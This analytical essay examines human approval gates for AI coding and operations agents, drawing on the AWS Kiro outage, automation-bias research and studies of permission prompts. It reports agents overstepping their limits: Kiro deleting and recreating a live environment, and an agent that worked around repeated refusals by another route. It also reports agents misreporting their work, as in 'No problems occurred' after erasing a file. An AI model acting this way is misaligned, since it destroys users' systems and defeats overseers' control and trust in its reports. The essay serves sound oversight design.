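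In mid-December 2025, a fault interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud services. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that an AI agent was involved. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* summarises the report, saying that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

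Amazon replied the next day that "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, had caused the event, not AI. It said the event affected a single service in one of its 39 regions, no customers had inquired about it, and the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role (a set of permissions that an account takes on) with "broader permissions than expected". Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. TechTarget points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that Kiro had deleted a production environment.

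The two sides also disagreed about where a second incident happened. The Financial Times's sources said AI tools had been at the centre of two outages. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and an AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event took place elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts of the December incident assign blame differently but are compatible. If an operator's role is too broad, an agent that inherits the operator's permissions can avoid a rule requiring second approval. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but the agent still matters because an engineer might well have hesitated before deleting a live environment to fix a fault. Neither account establishes whether the engineer saw Kiro's plan before the deletion. Even if Kiro did ask, its question would have gone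 to the person who wanted the repair, whose approval is no substitute for a second person's judgement.

The remedy is harder to assess because, as The Stack notes, Amazon did not specify who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers production access for an agent. If a peer reviews only the decision to give an engineer access, an agent can later use that access without further approval. If each change had required peer review, someone else would have checked the deletion before it happened.

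### What a senior signature adds

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported a stricter rule at Amazon's retail business after several outages, one of which lasted nearly six hours. According to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), senior vice-president Dave Treadwell reportedly wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg that there was no such requirement, and publicly denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a broader 90-day "code safety reset" on 335 critical systems, with two reviews before deployment. It is unclear whether the senior sign-off rule ever took effect, but other companies may well consider the same rule.

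Amazon said that only one of the retail outages involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one, according to the company's account in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A rule requiring a senior engineer to approve "AI-assisted changes" might not have applied, since a person made the change. If it had applied, the senior engineer would have caught the mistake only by knowing that the wiki was outdated or by checking the advice against the system. Amazon also said that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have, which requiring approval would not fix.

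A senior engineer can add knowledge of how systems depend on each other, and may find it easier to refuse approval. The signature alone seems to add less. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed, and found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on it. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this finding came from a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. DORA's survey results on formal approval, which included sign-off by senior managers, also suggest that the signature adds less.

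Senior people are also scarce. Nolan cites a 2025 survey by the software company Fastly in which nearly 30% of senior developers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of juniors. Sending every request to senior staff lengthens the queue. At the database company, an average proposal carries an expected loss of $2,000. If waiting for a senior engineer takes 20 minutes instead of ten, the downtime alone costs $2,000, so the gate would save no money on average even if the engineer caught every harmful repair. It would be better to require specific knowledge, such as experience of repairing that database, and to keep senior approval for the few actions with very large possible losses.

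### Whether a second approver helps

Requiring two approvers is the other common way to strengthen a gate. If each catches 70% of harmful proposals and their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, so together they catch 91%. For the database company, catching the additional 21% of harmful proposals prevents another $420 of loss per request.

Whether a second approver is worth paying for depends on when the two examine the request. If they work at the same time, the second adds only $100 in staff time, and the gate's net gain rises from $300 to $620 per request. If the second starts after the first has finished, the database is down for another ten minutes, and the gate loses $380 per request. Two approvers also refuse more sound repairs. If each wrongly refuses 5% of them and either can block a request, the pair refuses almost 10%. At $3,000 per wrong refusal, the extra refusals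 cost about $140 per request.

The 91% also depends heavily on independence. Two engineers who learned the system from the same outdated wiki will accept the same bad repair. Suppose that a share s of harmful proposals looks safe to both approvers, that each still catches a share d overall, and that their mistakes on the remaining proposals are independent. The pair's detection rate is then:

(1 − s) × [1 − (1 − d/(1 − s))²]

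With d at 70%, the benefit shrinks quickly as s grows:

| Harmful proposals that look safe to both | Each approver's rate on the rest | Pair's overall rate | Extra loss prevented per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 91% | $420 |
| 10% | 78% | 86% | $311 |
| 20% | 88% | 79% | $175 |
| 30% | 100% | 70% | $0 |

Pairs can also do worse because each person relies on the other. If both check less carefully and catch only 45% each, the pair catches about 70% even if their mistakes are independent, so the company pays two people to catch what one would catch alone.

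Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, found that pairs and individuals were equally likely to make errors when using automated aids. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes a matching experiment in which 144 students, 96 in pairs and 48 alone, flew simulated flights with an automated monitor. The monitor failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants knew that it could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, with no significant difference between pairs and individuals.

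Telling participants that they must verify the monitor's instructions did not help, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 with ordinary training to 2.59, but did not reduce the number of events they missed.

However, the experiment is a poor model of two careful approvers. Both students watched the same display, but only the first could press the buttons, and the second also had multiplication problems to do. The experiment shows that adding a partly occupied colleague may achieve nothing, but it didn't test two people who each had to reach a separate decision.

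Hospitals provide evidence closer to a real gate, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it. In a children's hospital in Sydney, observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses, but nurses did one for only 36, or 1%. In 92.5% of cases, one nurse told the other what to expect, such as the name of the drug, which invites the second nurse to confirm it. Error rates were almost identical with and without the required double-check, at 72 and 71 per 100 doses. Where the check was optional, nurses made fewer errors on the doses they chose to double-check, perhaps because they asked for help when unsure. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average.

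The Sydney observations could not show whether independent checks work, because almost nobody did them. In a later randomised simulation with 82 nurses, single checks caught 66.3% of planted errors and independent double-checks caught 77.7%. Two fully independent nurses at the single-check rate would have caught about 89%, so the pairs achieved roughly half the theoretical gain. Experienced nurses improved from 63.2% to 82.5% with double-checking, while nurses with less than five years' experience did not improve significantly. There was also evidence that the less experienced nurses made less effort when they knew a colleague would check after them.

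Other hospital research is consistent with double-checking having a small or unreliable benefit. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found three good-quality studies, only one of which linked double-checking to significantly fewer errors. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors could still be corrected when the nurses double-checked, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses discussed the incorrect step without noticing the error. According to *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a documented check may not have been independent.

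A company that uses two approvers should therefore have them decide without seeing each other's answers. The EDPS describes this parallel version of the "four-eyes principle" as a way to keep the first judgement from biasing the second. Giving the approvers different tasks should help more. One could read the agent's diagnosis while the other runs the repair on a copy of the database. The test run might expose a mistake in the wiki that both approvers believe.

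A second approver is easiest to justify for the riskiest requests. Among the 50 rebuilds, settings changes and deletions in the earlier example, 6% are harmful and each harmful one costs $130,000, so an independent second approver would prevent about $1,640 of loss per request. That is enough to justify the second approver even if the review adds another ten-minute wait. If a fifth of the harmful proposals look safe to both approvers, the benefit falls to about $680, and the second approver is worth having only if both review at the same time.

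### Who answers for a bad repair

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI embedded in products, Leaseurope gives the new date as 2 August 2028. An agent that repairs a shop's order database would probably not count as high-risk, but one that controls part of an electricity grid might.

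A legal duty to provide human oversight does not ensure that the oversight works. The EDPS lists twelve wrong assumptions about the technology, the people overseeing it, and how the two interact. These include assuming that the approver has the authority to decide and knows what to do, and that the system will hand over control when a case is unusual. The EDPS gives examples showing that each assumption can fail, but not how often. Its most useful advice for a repair gate is that organisations should treat a system as if it were acting alone when people rely heavily on its recommendations.

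Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. The promise of a human check makes a system look safe enough to use, even if the person cannot correct its faults. The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsuitable cancer treatments in some cases. Its providers relied on doctors to catch the errors, but many lacked the time or understanding to challenge the system's advice.

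The database company could make the same mistake. Suppose 2% of its present agent's proposals are harmful, and it could switch to a cheaper agent with a rate of 4%. Without a gate, the present agent costs $2,000 per request in expected losses. If managers choose the cheaper agent because an approver will check its proposals, the company loses $1,200 per request on harmful repairs that get through and spends $1,100 on approval. The total is $2,300 per request, more than the present agent costs without a gate.

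One reply to Green is that organisations will use flawed systems anyway, and that some checking is better than none. The same figures support this reply. If the company were going to use the cheaper agent regardless, the gate would cut its cost from $4,000 to $2,300 per request. The disagreement is therefore about whether the promise of oversight changes which systems organisations adopt. Organisations can limit that effect by deciding whether the agent is good enough before counting on the approver. A proposal by Laux, which the EDPS summarises, goes further and would have organisations justify each system in a written report and share the results of tests of their human oversight.

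The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology. An approver who has 30 seconds to judge a repair from the agent's summary alone is in that position. Amazon's phrase "user error" raises the suspicion that an engineer was blamed in this way, although the company also changed its access rules.

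Elish's idea does not excuse every approver. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. The EDPS reports that investigators faulted both her distraction and Uber's system, which did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Similarly, when an approver had time, evidence and the power to refuse but approved without reading, both the approver and the system can be at fault.

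People should be responsible for what they control, and a company can assign much of that responsibility before anything goes wrong. Approvers can answer for how they used the time and evidence they had. Whoever sets staffing and targets answers for whether approvers had enough time, and whoever manages the agent's permissions answers for any repair that bypassed the approval gate.

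## Presenting a request that the approver can judge

Approvers can refuse a bad repair only if the request lets them recognise it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works. It rates this as a strong safeguard but a heavy burden on the user, because every sensitive action needs explicit consent. The rating is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it depends on users knowing what they are consenting to. Often they don't know, because the prompt shows a command and leaves them to guess its effects.

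### What the request must show

At the database company, the agent could present the index rebuild like this:

> The orders database is slow because of a damaged index. Rebuilding the index is a safe, standard repair that will restore normal service. Do you approve?

All of this may be true, but it gives the approver nothing to check. It leaves out the command and the name of the index, and "safe" and "standard" are the agent's opinions. A better request for the same repair takes as little as possible from the agent:

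| Item | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Run `REINDEX INDEX orders_by_customer` once on the live database `orders-main` | The executor, which will run this text |
| Effects | On a copy from last night's backup, the rebuild took six minutes and changed no order data. The database cannot save new orders while it runs. | Test run |
| What it touches | The orders table, which the checkout and the warehouse both use | Company inventory |
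| Undo | Stopping midway leaves the damaged index in place. After it finishes, the only way back is another rebuild. | Tested procedure |
| Checks | Index: failed, 212 entries do not match the table. Free space: passed. Disk health: no result, timed out. | Monitoring software |
| Uncertainty | A damaged index is likely. A failing disk could cause the same errors, and the agent has not ruled it out. | Agent |
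| If nobody acts | Orders keep timing out, at $100 a minute. The number of bad entries has not grown in 20 minutes. | Monitoring software |

The unfinished disk check should make the approver hesitate. If the disk is failing, a rebuild will write heavily to it and could lose orders. The last row shows that there is time to repeat the check, which takes two minutes and costs $200 in downtime. A harmful repair costs $100,000 on average, so the wait is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.2% chance of preventing one. Without the last row, the approver would have to guess whether the damage was spreading.

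The short request contains no false statement, but it omits the disk check. This is a good reason to have software other than the agent fill in the list of checks and mark any missing results.

### Prompts that hide the effects

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of AI agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Of the 290, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated harm. Of the harmful cases with a known outcome, 40% involved damage that the user could not fully repair.

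User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent's actions go ahead automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (some reports fall into both groups). One prompt, from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, showed a dense line of code that checked whether a file existed, edited it and searched the result, when the only change was to replace one word. Short commands can be just as opaque. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

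These counts don't measure how often prompts fail, since people rarely file a report when a prompt works. But they suggest that clearer wording would solve only part of the problem, because in most of the 105 cases nobody was reading requests. Zhong and colleagues argue that excessive and uninformative prompts together drive users to allow everything. Their evidence is better for excessive prompts, since users said they switched prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session.

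The agent's own account afterwards can't replace a good request. In 68% of the harmful cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

### Running the command before deciding

Sometimes even an expert cannot judge a command from its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes `make clean && make` to clear out old build files and recompile a program. Depending on the project's clean-up instructions, the same command could delete only files that the computer can regenerate, or it could delete the source code and its history.

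Their system, Caper, runs each command first and then judges its effects. The agent works inside a container, an isolated environment on the computer. Caper saves a snapshot of the container, runs the command there with the network switched off, and records which files the command reads or changes and which connections it attempts. It condenses the record into a short effects report and compares the effects with the user's task. Caper keeps the result if the effects are acceptable. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something safer. A language model, not a person, makes the decision, so Caper is a form of automated screening.

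Wu and colleagues tested Caper on SABER, a set of 682 tasks in which an agent can do damage while working on a legitimate request. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks with no approval, 14.8% with the best of six existing systems and 6.7% with Caper. They also built a test of 102 tasks in which the harm is hidden inside a tool that the user asks the agent to run. The rates on this test were 71.6%, 35.3% and 7.8%, respectively. Each of these tasks also had a harmless version with the same request and command, and Caper blocked only one of the 102 harmless versions.

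The second test favours Caper because Caper is built to find hidden effects. The SABER tasks came from other researchers, so the smaller gap there is probably a better guide. Neither test included an attacker who knew about Caper and tried to evade it.

The most useful result for anyone designing a request comes from varying what the model saw in the second test:

| Evidence given to the model | Tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
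|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Observed effects, without the changed text | 13.7% | 2.9% |

Predictions prevented about as much harm as observations, since the difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks. But the predictions left the model so uncertain that it also blocked most harmless commands. At the database company, where a wrong refusal costs $3,000, refusing 61.8% of sound repairs would cost about $1,800 per request, while a gate that caught every harmful repair would prevent only $2,000 in losses. A request should therefore show observed effects wherever a trial is possible, and label predictions as predictions.

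Wu and colleagues did not test the effects report on people, who may use it better or worse than a model does. The approver still has to be able to interpret the report. When a weaker model judged requests, seeing the observed effects cut the share of harmless twins it blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm did not fall (25.5% of tasks without the report and 33.3% with it).

A trial also can't test everything. Caper can restore files, but nothing can recall a message that has left the container, so Caper switches the network off. A live database is even harder to test, because the company has to try the rebuild on a copy, which sits on a different disk, and then run it again on the real one. If the live disk is failing, the trial will succeed but the repair may fail, so the request must also include the disk check.

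### Whether the agent should argue for its repair

The best-known evidence against the idea that an agent should explain why it wants to make a repair comes from *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). In this experiment, 228 people, 72 of them experts, screened 48 real entries to a competition for health projects. They decided whether each entry should go forward, with a timer set to two and a half minutes. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. Each person was randomly assigned two of these three conditions and always had the full entry to read.

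Some of the criteria were factual, such as whether a prototype existed. Others were matters of judgement, such as whether the entry was good enough to deserve a reviewer's time. The written reasons made a difference only when the AI recommended rejection on a matter of judgement:

| AI's recommendation | Agreement without AI | With recommendation only | With reasons as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
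| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | About 80% | About 80% |
| Reject on a matter of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |

In every version of the study by Lane and colleagues, reasons increased agreement with the AI but apparently did not lead to better choices than the recommendation alone, though the versions differ on the details. An earlier version found that screeners who saw only the recommendation chose better entries, as rated by outside judges, than those who also saw reasons or those who had no AI. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), which covers 3,002 decisions, reports that both AI groups beat the group without AI. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the newest version finds that only the recommendation without reasons improved choices, and that reasons made people less likely to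 overrule the AI when it was wrong.

The experiment is not a close match for a repair gate. An agent that asks for approval is recommending "go ahead". The nearest equivalent in the experiment was a recommendation to "pass", and giving reasons for it made no difference. Reasons mattered where screeners had no fact to check. In a repair request, approvers are in that position with the diagnosis and with words such as "safe". GPT-4 also gave a percentage for each criterion, which Lane and colleagues say was not a true probability. An approver would learn more from the agent's record on similar faults than from "92% confident".

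DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in which lay people and primary care doctors judged images of skin lesions with an AI's help. When the AI was right, written explanations improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the answer alone did. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with explanations and by 14.6% with the answer alone.

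Explanations could therefore make approvers more accurate overall and still make a gate worse. At the database company, 98% of proposals are sound, so an approver who agrees more often will be right more often. But the gate recovers its cost by catching the other 2%. Each percentage point of detection is worth $20 per request, so losing 6.5 points, the size of the gap among lay people, would cut the gate's $300 gain by $130.

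Doctors, who are closer to skilled approvers, did better. Explanations didn't significantly change their accuracy compared with the answer alone, but their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. An approver who can tell when they might be wrong can ask for another check.

*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) also provides direct evidence that an explanation can expose a bad recommendation. Participants decided on loans using an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule it. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Approvers judged on downtime may avoid examining repairs closely for the same reason.

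In Chan's experiment, the explanation revealed a fact about how the AI had reached its answer. In the screening experiment, GPT-4 gave plausible reasons that need not reflect how it decided. This difference probably accounts for much of the disagreement over explanations. In the Amazon incident in which an engineer followed advice from an outdated wiki, an explanation that named the wiki page and its date would have given a reviewer something to check, unlike a fluent paragraph about why the advice was sound. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) cites work on explanations that can persuade even though they contain no useful information.

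Even relevant reasoning can make an approver overlook what only they know, as the experiment in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found. For example, an engineer may remember that a colleague is moving the orders database to new hardware that night, which the agent cannot know, but forget it while following a tidy argument about indexes. Several of Lane and colleagues' screeners suggested forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. A request could help approvers do this by showing the failed checks first and the agent's diagnosis last.

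Another option is to ask the agent to include the case against its own proposal, though the evidence for this is mixed. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites a fact-checking study in which evidence both for and against a claim reduced reliance on wrong AI answers. However, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested a related approach, in which the AI critiques a person's provisional decision. The critiques did not improve decisions, and people took longer than with a recommendation alone. For a repair, it may be enough to name the main rival diagnosis and the check that would decide between the two.

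An approver with doubts should run that check instead of questioning the agent further. MIT Sloan describes a study where consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged a language model's answers. As they pushed harder, the model's replies argued more strongly for its original answer, even when that answer was wrong.

### How much an approver can read

An approver has only a few minutes to review all this evidence. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully and 34% said they skim them. About a third said they look at the file the request names, and a quarter at the command or title. These answers are self-reported, so the share who read carefully is probably lower than 48%.

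In the survey, 42% of the practitioners said they sometimes cut short or skip the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Yet 58% wanted lasting logs of what the agent had done, and 46% wanted to see more clearly what it had accessed. A short request, with the full record available elsewhere, can limit what approvers have to read while still giving them access to this detail. At the database company, the approver would see the seven rows, with the command and its target at the top, and could open the logs if a row looked wrong.

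A fixed layout helps people read faster. In the 44-person study in *Less or More* (2025), structured explanations on very small screens reduced mental effort and the time people took to select an action that the AI recommended. That is relevant to an engineer reading a request on a phone at 3 a.m., but a gate is not meant to get recommendations accepted quickly, and the same layout could also speed up approval of harmful repairs.

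Caper's effects report suggests what a designer can safely cut. It is about 99% smaller than the raw record of a command, mostly because it drops routine events. When Wu and colleagues also removed the text showing how files had changed, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. In one task, a deployment tool had replaced a program's source code with a single comment. A report that said only "one file modified" would have been accurate but unhelpful. Similarly, when a repair changes a database setting, the approver needs to see both the old value and the new one.

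Salerno and colleagues also recommend showing whether anyone can reverse the action, and by what means, with a stronger warning if nobody can.

### Tying the approval to the exact action

An approval is a judgement about one action in one situation, so if either changes, nobody has judged what is about to happen. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described approving an action, after which the agent did something different from what they had expected.

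The executor can match a command to its approval with a fingerprint, a short code computed from the approved request that changes if any character in the request changes. It recomputes the fingerprint just before running the command and stops if the two differ. The fingerprint also has to cover any script the command calls. A fingerprint of `make clean` alone would match in both projects, including the one where the command deletes the source code.

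The situation is harder to specify because a live orders database changes every second, and an approval that depended on its whole state would lapse at once. The company can tie the approval to the facts that the approver relied on. Before the rebuild starts, the executor measures the free space again and looks for a new disk check result. If the space is too small or the disk has failed its check, the approval lapses and the agent has to ask again. An expiry time guards against changes in facts that nobody listed. Each new request costs about $1,000 in downtime, so the list should contain only facts that could change the decision.

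For ordinary files, software can avoid the gap between approval and action. YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues' file system, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user has reviewed them. The user sees what the agent added, altered, deleted or renamed, and only the user can make the changes permanent. The changes that take effect are therefore the ones the user inspected, just as Caper keeps the run it has judged. YoloFS still asks before an agent reads files with sensitive contents such as passwords, because nobody can undo a leak.

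Many approval prompts instead let one decision cover many later actions. The Codex prompt for replacing a single word also included an option to stop asking about the editing command, which can alter any file the agent can reach. Wang and colleagues note that each "always allow" expands what the agent may do, and that no product they examined had a principled way to narrow it again. A supervisor who wants small index rebuilds to skip approval should write a standing rule rather than rely on someone clicking "always allow" during an outage.

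A refusal can also be too narrow, because an agent can easily get around one that covers only the exact command. In another account from the interviews, an agent stopped asking after several refusals and carried on by some other route. The user could not tell whether it was still respecting the limits. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. If the approver refuses the rebuild because the disk may be failing, the agent should not be free to delete and recreate the index, because that writes to the same disk. The refusal should therefore block all heavy writes to that disk until the check has finished, and the executor has to enforce it.

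## Keeping approval from becoming automatic

An approver can have a clear request, the authority to refuse it and enough time to review it, and still approve it without reading. Experiments point to several causes: attention that fades over time, reliance on a system that is usually right, the rarity of harmful cases, habit, competing work, and pressure to keep things moving. Distinguishing these causes matters because a remedy for one, such as more frequent breaks, may do nothing for another.

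### Fading attention and a usually correct system

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, found that fading attention could not fully explain why people miss the failures of a machine they are watching. Forty people operated a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. They had to notice any malfunction that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the rest. After about 20 minutes, participants were much worse at detecting the routine's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied.

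Both groups had been watching for the same length of time, so time alone cannot explain the gap. People seem to learn that they can stop watching a machine that behaves consistently. The gap also depended on participants having other tasks. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

The database agent's reliability has stayed constant at 98% for months, and the engineers who approve its repairs have other work to do.

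Skitka also measured what people lose by having an automated aid. The set-up was similar to that of the experiment with pairs, but all 80 students worked alone, and only half had the aid. The flights included 100 events that needed a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. The aid again failed to report six events and gave six wrong instructions.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, compared with 0.18 of the same six for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one person followed none.

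Despite these errors, the aid raised the students' average score from 83.7 to 88.7 correct responses out of 100, so the average alone would have made it look like a success. The students underestimated the aid, judging its instructions to be about 82% accurate when they were 94% accurate. People can evidently follow a machine they doubt, so telling approvers that the agent makes mistakes may lower their trust in it without changing what they check.

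If the database company's approvers approved harmful proposals as often as the students followed wrong instructions, their detection rate would be about 35%. The gate would then prevent $693 of loss per request at a cost of $1,100. Engineers should do better than students who had a few minutes' practice, but they would need a detection rate of 55% for the gate to break even.

Expertise only partly protects reviewers from accepting wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it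 was wrong. For the most experienced, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

The students had to look at another part of the screen to discover that the aid was wrong, and they may not have looked. The radiologists had the contradicting evidence in front of them. An approver therefore needs to see the failed disk check, but may still give it less weight than the agent's recommendation. The effect is probably smaller in practice than in the experiment, since the AI was simulated and the researchers chose when it would be wrong.

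Researchers disagree about whether failing to monitor a machine and following its bad advice are one problem or two. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, place Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 synthesis among the works that emphasise the overlap and trace both to shared mechanisms of attention and decision-making. If that is right, ensuring that approvers are well rested addresses only part of the problem.

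Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants. They draw on an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, who concluded that automation bias appears even when people have only one task, and that it grows with the difficulty of verifying the machine's answer. This seems to contradict the 1993 result that people with nothing else to do monitored very well, but the difficulty of the check may explain the difference. A glance at a gauge shows whether an engine has malfunctioned, while a radiologist has to interpret the whole image. Freeing approvers from other work should help most where they can verify a repair easily, and least where they have to redo the diagnosis to check it.

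### When harmful requests are rare

At the database company, one in every 50 proposals is unsound. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Radiologists, airport screeners and drivers are susceptible to it, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

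A computer game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item provided enough data to study much rarer targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items of kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the items of the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

The frequency of each kind of target mattered, so an overall rate of harm can make the task look easier than it is. The psychologist Stephen Mitroff points out that up to 1% of routine mammograms may show cancer, while any one sign of cancer can be ten times rarer. Likewise, if the company's four harmful proposals a month were spread evenly over ten kinds, such as rebuilding on a failing disk or changing the wrong table, each kind would make up 0.2% of requests, and an approver would see each one about once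 every two and a half months.

These percentages come from picture searches and shouldn't be applied to an approval gate, because judging a repair is a different task. But an approver who has seen hundreds of requests in the same layout may well start to scan them like pictures. Harmful proposals also become rarer as the agent improves, which makes this problem worse. Halving their number halves the loss that would occur without a gate, but it also gives approvers half as many chances to learn what a harmful proposal looks like.

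### Repeated prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most direct test of approvers under repeated prompts. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

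Only 143 of the 1,053 (13.6%) refused the command. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring, could explain the decline. But a tester who met the dangerous command after 50 harmless ones had also been working longer and had learned that danger was rare, and either of these could explain it too. The experiment cannot separate these causes.

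Reviewers' mistakes early in a session are more worrying than their decline as they tire. Turan's simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action until fatigue set in, but five out of six real testers approved the command even early in a session. They may have brought a habit of approving commands from their own work, or they may never have understood the commands well enough to refuse them.

The 13.6% figure may be too low for a company's own engineers, because the testers were not protecting their own code and had nothing to lose, and because Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these prompts. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which normally makes people more careful.

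At a detection rate of 13.6%, the database company's gate would prevent $272 of loss per request, a quarter of what the gate costs during an outage. It would still save money on preventive repairs, where waiting costs nothing and a review costs $100. At 5%, the detection rate among testers who had already seen 50 prompts, reviewing preventive repairs would only just break even.

### Other work and pressure to keep things moving

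In Skitka's experiment, students with an automated aid were less vigilant, but this apparently did not help them with their most demanding task, which was keeping a moving target centred with a joystick. Their tracking was not significantly better than that of students without the aid, and they found the session just as difficult.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Half said that agents had reduced their workload but also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. These activities included tracking changes across several files, sessions or agents. A manager who counts only the hours an agent saves may give the people who approve its work too much else to do.

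The volume of code also puts pressure on reviewers. In the same survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produced. Romeo and Conti also list time pressure among the conditions that earlier reviews linked to automation bias. Incentives can have the same effect without a deadline, as the bonuses did in Chan's loan experiment.

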